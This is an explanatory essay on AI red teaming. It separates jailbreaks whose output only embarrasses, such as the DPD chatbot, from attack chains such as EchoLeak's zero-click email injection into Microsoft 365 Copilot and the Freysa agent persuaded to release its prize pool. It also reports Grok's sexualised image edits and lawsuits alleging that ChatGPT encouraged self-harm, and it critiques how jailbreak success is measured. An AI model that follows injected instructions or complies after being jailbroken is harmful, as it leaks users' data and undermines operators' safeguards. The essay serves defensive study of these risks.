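# Demonstrative jailbreaks and consequential attack chains in AI red teaming

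## Jailbreaks, prompt injections and attack chains

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it, with its owner's consent or under published rules, to find failures before others do. AI red teamers mostly attack large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots and assistants. Much of what they report is jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards so that it does what its makers trained it or set it up to refuse. A demonstrative jailbreak mainly shows that someone can get past a safeguard, and its output causes no harm itself. An attack chain is a sequence of steps, each making the next possible, that ends in a harm such as stolen data, stolen money or control of a computer. The same jailbreak can be only a demonstration in one product and a step in an attack chain in another.

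In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the parcel firm DPD, found its support chatbot useless for his query and tried other requests. The bot swore at him, wrote a poem about how terrible DPD was and, when he asked it to exaggerate, called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. One post about it drew 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of its chat.

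A year later, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a worker's mail and files, pass internal data to an attacker's server. They named the flaw EchoLeak. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attacker as an outsider who cannot use Copilot and can only send the company an email. When the employee who received the email later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the hostile message along with other material and sends the data out. Security researchers call such an attack zero-click because the victim does not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim made it public, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it.

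Most people would call EchoLeak the worse failure, although the model itself behaved no worse. In both cases, a model followed instructions that its developers would have wanted it to ignore. But Beauchamp asked for the insults himself and received text on his own screen. In EchoLeak, a stranger wrote the instructions, Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, and the result was sent outside the company without anyone having looked at it.

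### How a model comes to refuse

Safeguards come in layers. Developers first train the model to refuse requests they consider harmful. The company building a product then adds system instructions, which precede every conversation and tell the model what the product is for and what to avoid. Many products also have classifiers, which are separate automated checks that block harmful requests or outputs. EchoLeak got past three safeguards that Copilot had in early 2025: a classifier that looked for hostile instructions in incoming content, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule that limited which sites an answer could contact.

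Training and system instructions do not change what a model is able to do. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a boundary between what a model can do and what it will do, and a jailbreak as a way across that boundary. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft gave much the same account when he disclosed a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models. He described its effect as "narrowing the gap between what the model is capable of doing" and what it is willing to do (quoted in Security Boulevard, *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models*, 2024). He added that this kind of attack affects only the model and does not give access to other users' data, take control of the system or carry data out of it.

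A jailbreak by itself gives the user access only to what the model already contains, with whatever permissions the user already has. Microsoft (2024) illustrates this with a request for instructions for making a firebomb. Most models learned this information in training and their filters block it, but a conversation that moved gradually toward the subject drew it out. Microsoft has since blocked that approach in its own filters, but concedes that models remain vulnerable to variations on it.

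It also points out that a model given the same input twice may not produce the same output, so a model that usually refuses a request may still sometimes comply. It advises people who build on these models to assume that any of them could be jailbroken and to limit the damage when that happens. On that view, testers should examine what an attacker can do after getting past the safeguard, since someone eventually will.

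It is unclear whether Beauchamp bypassed any safeguard. According to the BBC, the bot needed very little persuading, and DPD blamed an update that had gone wrong. The screenshot would look the same whether a safeguard was missing that day or a clever customer had defeated it.

### What an agent adds

An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by reading mail, running code or making payments. Russinovich's description still holds for an agent, but "what the model is capable of" includes everything its tools allow. In most companies, a model that can only write text can do little harm, but one with access to the finance department's payment system could lose the company the full balance of the account.

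An agent also reads a lot of text that its user did not write. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), an article for general readers based on the research paper of the same name, traces the underlying problem to how language models process this text. Ordinary software keeps the commands it runs separate from the data it handles. A language model takes in its developer's instructions, the user's question and a retrieved email as one continuous sequence, and nothing in its design marks the email as information only. The model can therefore follow an instruction contained in the email.

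The programmer Simon Willison (2025) attributes the danger to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and some way for data to get out. He counts EchoLeak as an extended version of a pattern already seen in a dozen products. Such attacks require very little agency from the AI system. EchoLeak worked even though Copilot could not send an email by itself, because Copilot could read and its answers could reach the outside.

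### Who attacks whom

Prompt injection means getting an attacker's instructions into what a model reads. It is indirect when the instructions arrive in a web page, email or file that the user did not write. Willison coined the term in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Critics object to the analogy because programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by enforcing strict rules on what a form accepts, but can't enforce such rules on free-flowing language. According to Brodt and colleagues, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that treating prompt injection as the same problem is a dangerous misunderstanding.

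Writers often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In Willison's definitions, which appear in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking tries to subvert safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection targets an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. Microsoft uses the terms more loosely. Its 2024 post with the firebomb example classes indirect prompt injection as one of two families of jailbreak, while another Microsoft post from the same month does the reverse and calls jailbreaks "direct prompt injection attacks". Brodt and colleagues treat the two as successive steps. Injection gets the instructions in front of the model, and jailbreaking, the second of seven stages in their scheme, overcomes the model's refusal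 to follow them.

The terminology may never settle, but these sources mostly agree on distinguishing jailbreaks from indirect prompt injections by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer's rules, whereas in an indirect prompt injection, an outsider works against the user. Microsoft similarly separates an authorised operator who wants to extend their own powers from a third party who plants something in the data. Brodt and colleagues describe the user's role as shifting from attacker to victim.

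Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot wants the result and is usually the first person to see it, whereas the victim of an injection has not asked for anything unusual and may never find out about the attack. One poisoned web page can also affect everyone whose assistant reads it. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* says that people are more aware of jailbreaks, but that indirect attacks carry the greater risk because they can give outsiders access to privileged information.

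Some cases are hard to sort by who attacks whom. A user who types hostile instructions into a company's application is performing a prompt injection by Willison's definition, but is working against the developer, as a jailbreaker does. A single email can also involve both techniques, if it carries instructions that the model would normally refuse along with text to overcome the refusal. Brodt and colleagues observe that if the injected text asks for something the model would ordinarily do, getting the text in front of the model may be enough, without a jailbreak. An office assistant is meant to find and summarise files, so a model that resisted every jailbreak ever tried on it could still hand over a company's documents, and a low jailbreak rate is a poor measure of that risk.

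### Four routes from a failure to a consequence

Knowing who attacked whom does not yet tell how much harm came of it. A failure can lead to a consequence in four ways.

1. The output does harm directly, because a person who reads it is hurt or misled by it. When Snap launched its chatbot in 2023 it warned users, the BBC recalls, that answers might be biased, incorrect, harmful or misleading.
2. The output gives useful help to a person who then does the harm. Microsoft's list of risks includes workable instructions for crimes, and ransomware, the malicious software that locks a victim's files for money. How serious this is depends on the capability gain (also called uplift): how far the jailbroken model takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available.
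3. The output triggers an action by the system. EchoLeak belongs here. So does a loan or hiring system whose decisions an applicant can control, or the demonstration that Schneier and colleagues recount in which a hostile calendar invitation ended with a secret video stream of a person who had only asked about upcoming meetings.
4. The output embarrasses the operator and does nothing else. Microsoft has a place for this in its list too, as misbehaviour that is "newsworthy and screenshot-able", a few lines below stolen data.

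What a failure leads to depends on the product at least as much as on the failure itself. A month before the DPD affair, a car dealership's chatbot agreed to sell a customer a Chevrolet for one dollar. The BBC presents this as another mishap, after which people laughed and the chat feature disappeared. Schneier and colleagues, who seem to have the same episode in mind, list cars sold for a dollar among the tangible malicious outcomes of attacks on agents, next to cryptocurrency transferred to an attacker's wallet. The BBC reports only a promise in the chat, not a sale, so embarrassment looks like the better description of what happened. If the same bot were connected to the dealer's ordering system, the dealer could lose a car through the same conversation, with no change to the model or the prompt.

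Hidden text in a document works the same way. If a person asks a chatbot to summarise a job application and hidden instructions make the summary too flattering, the damage is one bad summary, which the reader may well catch. *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* describes a more consequential case, in which an AI screening tool reads the résumé and the hidden text moves it to the top of the ranking. Other applicants then lose their places without anyone having seen the hidden text.

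Microsoft argues that a jailbreak is only a technique, so it should have no severity of its own, and that severity should follow from the consequence of the whole event. Its rule of thumb is that harmful content shown to a single user is an isolated and limited incident, which becomes more severe if the system carries out automated actions or if other people can see the content. This is a sensible guide for a company running an office assistant, but it fits badly when the output helps someone do harm. Instructions for a serious weapon would also appear on one user's screen, but if they were correct and hard to find elsewhere, the number of people who saw them would be a very poor measure of the danger. Microsoft's own list of risks includes dangerous capabilities of this kind, so the rule of thumb covers less than the list does.

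### When a chain is also a demonstration

Whether a system is a chatbot or an agent does not determine whether its failures are harmful. A chatbot can give a criminal useful help through a chat window alone, while most of the famous published attacks on agents have no known victims.

EchoLeak is the plainest example. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being used to steal data from a production system. The "real-world" in their title refers to the product, which customers were using. They also report that Aim built the attack as a proof of concept, told Microsoft privately, and published it after the hole was closed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's research agent when connected to a Gmail account, succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests.

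On December 3, 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, published the latest chains for the security company Cato Networks, three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that again needed only an unread email. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft made its repairs on September 17, November 11 and November 15, all before publication, and that Cato knows of no use by real attackers. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, identifies the finders as the team that had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier, and quotes their verdict that "too little progress has been made". The headline on Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) gives the impression that real attackers were involved, because it refers to hackers, a campaign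 and victims.

The DPD incident did more known damage than EchoLeak. DPD lost part of its customer support and some of its reputation, while no Microsoft customer is known to have lost a file. EchoLeak still deserved more alarm, because the researchers had shown that every step up to the theft worked in a product that companies relied on. A criminal who had found the flaw first would only have had to send the email. Nothing in the BBC's account suggests that a more skilful customer could have got anything from DPD's bot beyond more offensive text.

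"No known exploitation" is also a weaker claim than "no exploitation", and its strength depends on who makes it. To the employee, an EchoLeak theft would have looked like a broken link or image. In ShadowLeak, the data left from the service's own servers, so the victim's browser and company monitoring might have recorded nothing. A vendor that can search its own server logs is much better placed to say that nothing happened than a customer or the outside researchers who found the flaw.

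Criminals have meanwhile started to try this method. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda has found phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, that also contain hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. The emails show that attackers outside the laboratory think the method is worth trying, but not that it has led to a theft.

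## When one output is enough to do harm

A single failure does harm by itself when no other system has to act on the output, nobody has to buy materials or write more code, and no employee has a chance to reject it. A chatbot's instructions for a firebomb don't meet these conditions, because a person still has to decide to build one and succeed. An insult to a customer does meet them, but it does very little harm. Serious harm can follow directly when making the content is itself the injury, when the reader is the person at risk, or when the model is the last control over something valuable.

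### When making the content is the injury

In late 2025, the social network X let users edit posted pictures with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People used it to digitally undress strangers, some of them children. In the opinion piece *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that a photograph and a few words were enough. Users didn't need a jailbreak because there were so few safeguards to bypass. Vergnolle argues that Grok's makers had removed the safeguards or never built them.

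The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated about three million sexualised images of men, women and children in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Center used AI to help analyse a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made, then scaled up the result. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised.

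The Center's estimate of 23,000 images of children rests on roughly a hundred pictures, about 0.5% of its sample, so Vergnolle's "at least 23,000" overstates its certainty. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out that the Center also did not assess whether people had consented to the edits. But even if nine out of ten had, about 300,000 images would have been made without consent.

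In the Grok case, the user targeted a person in a photograph who took no part in the exchange, and Grok complied. This fits neither of the usual patterns of attacker and target. Grok also posted the result on X, so making the image and publishing it were one step.

It is harder to say whether an image that never leaves the user's screen also causes injury, but legislators have been moving towards the view that it does. Britain's Online Safety Act deals mainly with what people encounter on a platform. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that the Act gave the regulator, Ofcom, no power to investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images. X restricted the feature on January 14, 2026, but Engadget noted reports that the separate Grok app was still generating images that undressed real people.

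Newer laws apply to the tool itself. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* reports that Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let users generate nudified images since August 1, 2026, with fines of $500,000, and that xAI failed to get a court to block the law. A similar EU ban took effect on December 2. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen argues that removing content after the harm is "not nearly enough".

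A Dutch case shows how much one demonstration can prove when the output is itself the harm. Offlimits, a centre against online abuse, asked an Amsterdam court to stop Grok from undressing people in images. Tech Policy Press reports that at the March 2026 hearing, xAI's lawyers said the company had had stringent safeguards since January 20. Offlimits answered with screenshots of Grok still producing sexualised content from a real person's photograph. The court found that X and xAI had failed to show that their measures worked, and held that both companies must prevent unlawful outputs even though users write the prompts (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). The penalty for violating the ban is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) says the ban in effect applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where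 the people in a picture live.

Screenshots of DPD's chatbot swearing showed only that it could swear. In the Amsterdam case over Grok's images, each new image would itself have caused further injury, so the court granted an injunction on evidence that Grok could still make one.

Responsibility is still disputed elsewhere. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly generating child sexual abuse material with Grok. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that xAI was also facing suits that argue the company is responsible. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, says the regulator was still gathering evidence and had reached no finding on illegal content. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse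 material as a "low risk item".

### When the reader is the person at risk

In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October the legal group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a Californian with bipolar disorder claims that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. These are plaintiffs' allegations, not findings.

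No attacker appears in any of these accounts, and a medical case makes that even clearer. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued after she died. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. If that is right, a person asked a health question and got a dangerous answer. A red team that only tried to break refusals would not have found the problem, since a model can give bad medical advice without refusing anything.

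Some users in distress presumably argue a chatbot out of a refusal, which makes them jailbreakers by the usual definition. It would be odd to treat the failure as less serious for that reason, since the safeguard was there to protect them.

These cases meet the condition less clearly than the images do. A sexual image of a child does harm as soon as it exists, whereas text does harm through its effect on the reader, and a relative or a doctor may step in. The plaintiffs will also have to prove how much a conversation contributed to a death, which is hard. But once the reader has seen the text, the remaining protection is the judgement of someone who may be ill, very young or in despair, and designers shouldn't rely on that.

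### When the model is the last control

In November 2024 players of an online game paid to send messages to Freysa, an agent that held a pot of cryptocurrency. Freysa had instructions never to release the money, and the players tried to talk it into doing so. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 people made 482 attempts. The first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78% more, and 70% of the fees went into the pot. By that formula the final message cost about $420.

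One player posed as a security auditor, and another appealed to trust between humans and machines. The winner persuaded Freysa that its function for approving outgoing payments was meant for incoming ones, then offered a donation. Freysa approved the transfer, and the winner received $47,316.05.

According to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the game's code, the model's output determined whether the funds were transferred. The winner therefore did not need to steal a password or break into a server. If a company gives a model the same authority over its accounts, only the model's refusal prevents an unauthorized transfer.

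Freysa refused 481 of 482 attempts but still lost the whole prize pool. Its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a test counts as successful, was about 0.2%, which would look excellent in a table of test results. When one success ends the game, the number of attempts an attacker can make matters more than the percentage. Only the rising fees limited attempts here, and the growing prize gave people more reason to pay them.

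The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an entry in an incident monitor whose text is AI-generated, classes the transfer as a realised incident with harm to property. That seems too simple, because the organisers had invited people to win the money, the players knew the rules, and their own fees had increased the prize. Freysa is more useful as evidence of how such an arrangement fails than as an example of harm to a victim. After later rounds, The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reported that humans had won every game so far, and more than $80,000 in all.

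### Promises and insults that led nowhere

The car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a Chevrolet for one dollar failed in much the same way as Freysa. In both cases, a user talked the model into agreeing to give away something valuable. But Freysa's approval itself made the payment, whereas someone at the dealership would still have had to prepare the papers, take the dollar and hand over the keys.

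DPD's bot had even less to give away. A business can reasonably want to avoid such an embarrassment, but it harmed DPD itself, and roughly as much as any other bad day on social media would have.

### How Microsoft sorts reports of harmful content

Companies that invite reports of AI failures need a way to tell these cases apart. Microsoft publishes its criteria for staff and outside researchers in a document it calls a bug bar. One half covers security flaws, which Microsoft rates by what an attacker could do with other people's data and accounts. The other half covers 11 categories of content issues, including hate speech, election integrity, self-harm, sexual content and inappropriate language. Microsoft assigns no severity to these and decides only whether a reported issue is in scope for investigation.

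The document's criteria are the depth of the model's response, the availability of the information elsewhere and the nature of the user's interaction. It focuses mainly on finished services rather than experimental ones. It doesn't explain how the three criteria combine or how any category is usually decided, so an outsider can't tell whether a parcel company's chatbot that swears would be in scope.

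Public availability is a much better test for some categories than for others. The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers only content with information that is "not readily available publicly", and the entry on malicious uses has a similar test. Both concern help that a person would go on to use. The test doesn't work for a sexual image of a real woman, because the harm to her is no smaller when many similar pictures are already online. Who asked for the image and who else could see it would matter much more, and the nature of the interaction is the only one of Microsoft's factors that could cover either.

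Child sexual abuse material is on the list, but Microsoft's security response centre does not accept reports of it and directs people to other channels. It gives no reason, but the reason is probably legal. Testers normally prove a jailbreak by attaching the output, and in many countries it would be a crime to attach this material. Outside testers therefore cannot demonstrate failures involving the most serious content in the usual way.

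Microsoft does not rate reports of harmful content, although the filter it sells to developers assigns a severity level to every category of harm it detects. The filter grades a piece of text or a picture, while a report concerns a product, its users and the chance that the failure will happen to them, which is much harder to put on a scale. The software company Red Hat goes further and does not class harmful content as a security vulnerability at all.

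Sorting reports into two groups doesn't show which are most urgent. A slur in an office assistant and a tool that makes fake nude images of schoolchildren could both be labeled in scope. Microsoft describes the arrangement as provisional and invites more reports on societal harm, so it may well add ratings later.

### Is offensive text trivial?

A sceptic could say that most content failures deserve no rating because offensive text is trivial. People can type insults themselves, and someone who asks for an insult and gets one is no worse off. That is surely right about DPD's bot. People who take content failures more seriously can point to scale, audience and repeated exposure, but some of these replies are stronger than others.

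Total harm depends on how much harm each output does as well as on scale. The post about DPD reached a large audience but may have done very little harm overall, because it did almost none to each viewer and most were probably amused. Grok's images each depicted a person who could be harmed. Image-editing software could already make such pictures, but Grok made them faster and easier to produce, and so far more common. For the people pictured, that increase matters more than whether the kind of harm is new. The New York Times found that a few days of Grok's output surpassed the collections of sexualised deepfakes from other websites.

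Even a single output can do more or less harm depending on who sees it. In *Beyond CVSS*, Barlow (2026) compares hateful language in the marketing of a children's book with the same language on a company's internal page. Barlow writes for Intigriti, which runs bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws. She argues that the payment should depend on the outcome, how reliably it recurs and who is exposed to it. By that standard, a crude jailbreak that produces something harmful should earn more than an elegant one whose output the company doesn't care about.

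That is a better rule than paying for cleverness, but Intigriti's version measures severity largely by how much the failure would have harmed the client. The women in Grok's pictures were not necessarily xAI's customers, and their injury harmed the company only when courts and regulators acted. A severity table that a client helps to write around its own worst cases could easily leave out people like them.

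Of the replies, repeated exposure has the least evidence behind it so far, and possibly the most at stake. In the Canadian suit, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026), the mother alleges that the chatbot failed to intervene over 18 months. If she is right, each message could be sympathetic, mildly worded and acceptable to a tester who reads it alone, while the whole conversation keeps an ill person away from help. Most jailbreak reports consist of one striking exchange, but to find this failure, testers would have to follow conversations for as long as real users have them. With no attacker involved, they might have nothing striking to report.

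## What a jailbroken answer adds to what an attacker already has

A jailbreak that produces instructions for a crime does harm only if the instructions help someone commit it. Testers usually record whether the model answered, which is easier to observe. The answer may be too vague or inaccurate to use. Even a correct answer may add nothing, because the attacker could have found the same information with a search engine or asked a model that doesn't refuse.

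Most published figures measure compliance. A 90% attack success rate usually means that an automated judge accepted a response to nine test requests in ten, not that nine attackers in ten would get what they wanted.

### How testers arrive at a success rate

To calculate a success rate, testers collect a set of forbidden requests and send each one to the model, usually disguised by a jailbreak. They may try each request once or hundreds of times. A person, a word-matching program or another language model then judges which responses count as successes.

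Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures what it claims to measure. In their medical parallel, nobody should prefer a new drug because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old drug's three-year rate.

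Jailbreak tests can include requests that usage policies don't clearly prohibit. A large evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods used 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' policies, including one for tips on using adult dating apps and one about how adult websites' subscriptions work. In some categories, models answered 80% or more of the requests without any jailbreak. The evaluation reported that one jailbreak got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 past OpenAI's ban on political activities more than 80% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that the policy plainly allowed.

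The number of attempts can distort a comparison just as badly. Huang and colleagues reported success rates on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an older one. They generated 392 responses to each request with their own attack and counted the most promising one, but generated only one response per request with the older attack. If a model gives a harmful answer only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

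Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repeating requests without a jailbreak. They put each of the 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times and succeeded at least once for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model and most of the others under 60%, though with a different judge.

Judging an attack by the best of many tries is reasonable if the attacker can retry easily and recognise success. The player who emptied Freysa's pot could see the money arrive. But someone who asks a model for help with a weapon because they lack the expertise may not be able to tell which of 392 answers is the sound one.

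The judge's mistakes can also make one model look safer than another. On average, testers will report this rate:

reported rate = (share of real successes the judge accepts × real success rate) + (share of real failures it accepts × real failure rate)

Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two models. On the first model, the judge counts 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones as successes, so the testers report a 60% success rate. On the second, it counts 76% and 16%, so they report 46%. The reported rates differ even though the models are equally easy to break and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. In a similar real case, two kinds of judge frequently mistook a safe style of response from Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

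A single confirmed failure, such as one shown in the screenshots that Offlimits took to court in Amsterdam, is still valid evidence. A tester who only wants to prove that a failure exists doesn't need to measure how often it occurs.

### Grading the answers

In 2024 Souly and colleagues published StrongREJECT, a benchmark aimed at "empty jailbreaks", in which a model appears to comply but gives the attacker little of use. *SceneJailEval*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, lists StrongREJECT's three criteria as whether the model clearly refused, how specific the answer was and how credible it was. This improved on counting refusals, but a language model did the grading, and a grader without expert knowledge may find a wrong answer credible.

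*JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) grades a jailbroken answer in parts. A language model splits the forbidden request into at most five sub-questions and weights each by its importance to the attacker. Other steps remove irrelevant sentences from the answer and match the rest to the sub-questions. A judge then marks each sub-answer from 0 to 1, and the weighted sum is the final score. An answer that recommends mixing suitable ingredients in suitable proportions scores badly because it specifies neither.

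The team labelled 400 pairs of requests and responses by hand as failed, partly successful or successful. When partial successes counted as successes, JADES agreed with the human labels 98.5% of the time. Agreement fell to 86.3% with three separate categories, so the method is better at spotting useless answers than at telling a partial answer from a complete one.

It lowered most of the published success rates when applied to existing attacks. One attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from above 93% to 69%. Complete answers made up at most a quarter of the successes for every attack tested, so this attack got a complete answer to at most about 17% of requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may well give fuller answers once they comply.

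Chu and colleagues also found answers that were detailed but wrong, so they added a fact-checking step. On 200 responses to 50 harmful questions with reference answers from Wikipedia, accuracy was 97% with the step, over ten points higher than without it. But if a tester can check an answer against Wikipedia, an attacker could have read it there. The test shows whether the answer is right, but gives almost no evidence about whether the jailbreak was worth the effort.

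*SceneJailEval* (Jiang et al., AAAI 2026) adapts the criteria to the kind of harm, since accuracy matters for a poison recipe but not for hate speech. It sorts responses into 14 scenarios, each with its own criteria, and scores harm by authenticity, specificity, severity and the number of people it could affect. This is a sensible correction, but none of the four scores accounts for what the attacker could have found elsewhere.

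### How much quality a jailbreak costs

To test whether jailbreaking makes answers worse, researchers could compare a jailbroken model's bomb instructions with those of the same model without safeguards. But few people are competent to grade either set, and outside researchers seldom have access to the unprotected model. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

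The researchers instructed or trained several Llama 3.1 models to refuse maths or biology questions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking, so that its existing safeguards would make it refuse them. To check that rewording alone didn't cause wrong answers, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form. They then applied up to eight jailbreaks to each model and marked the answers. In one problem about smuggled goods, a jailbroken model explained its working in detail but arrived at 7 kilograms, when the correct answer was 20.

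They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy covers only responses in which the jailbreak got past the refusal, so it measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the attack works. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model originally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. The attack that reduced accuracy most, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, had a tax of about 91%, so the model solved only about 8 problems in 100. Another attack, which shows the model many examples of compliance, reduced its accuracy very little. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two rewriting attacks got past the refusal more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

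Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack succeeded and how good its answers were. An attack that mostly produces wrong answers could therefore rank first by success rate.

This loss has shrunk in newer models, so defenders can take less comfort in it than they once did. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Anthropic models, using harmless biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real products. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with the longest time to reason, lost 7.7%. On all five sets of questions, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

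Most of these jailbreaks hide the request in a code, and much of the weaker models' loss of accuracy came from failing to decode it. Stronger models decode the request and answer it. The best attack in the study instead leaves the question unchanged and adds text that misleads the classifier. It got past Anthropic's classifiers 92% to 100% of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%.

This seems to contradict Nikolić and colleagues, who compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 and found that the larger models lost about as much as the smaller ones. But the rewriting attacks that did the most damage in 2025 were not among the 28, all of which apply a fixed template. An attack that rewrites a request may change the question, and a more capable model can't do much to correct that. So the newer result is good evidence that capable models can understand a disguised request, but weaker evidence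 that jailbreaks in general no longer cause these losses.

Across the five models, the loss was 21.8% on questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a task with several steps and tools, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe. Their advice is fairly credible because they work for Anthropic, which would benefit from the opposite conclusion. Anthropic has also released stronger models since, which will lose less if the trend holds.

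### Compared with what?

The jailbreak tax compares a model with itself. To measure capability gain, testers need a counterfactual comparison with what the same attacker could do without the jailbroken model:

capability gain = chance of completing the task with the jailbroken model − chance with the best available alternative

Without the jailbreak, an attacker might use a search engine, a weaker model that answers the same request, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Testers can roughly compare these with the jailbroken model by giving each the same request. This kind of comparison became important in the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Some severity scales for jailbreaks now rate capability gain separately.

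A jailbreak can have no tax and still give an attacker no gain, if a free model does the task equally well. But an attacker whose alternative was Sonnet 4.5 could gain from jailbreaking Opus 4.6 even if the jailbreak made its answers somewhat worse, because a jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored an ordinary Sonnet 4.5.

Comparing answers is easy, but an attacker may lack something other than a good answer. Controlled trials test this by giving people a task and letting only some of them use AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) presents the largest and longest randomised trial so far of novices doing complex biology in a physical laboratory. Participants with language models found it easier to start tasks and got further through the procedures, but they were no more likely to finish within the trial. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful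 than any individual model. The researchers suggest that demonstrations may be better than text for learning skills such as keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

This trial is the best evidence that high scores on biology questions can overstate the practical help a model gives, but it does not settle how much danger there is. The finding that people got further is suggestive at best, because it came from exploratory analysis. Even so, an attacker without the trial's deadline might turn that progress into a finished result. The participants were also beginners, so the result may not apply to a trained biologist who is missing one piece of knowledge. Finally, the models date from mid-2025, and a laboratory trial takes so many months to run and analyse that attackers have better models by the time anyone reads the result.

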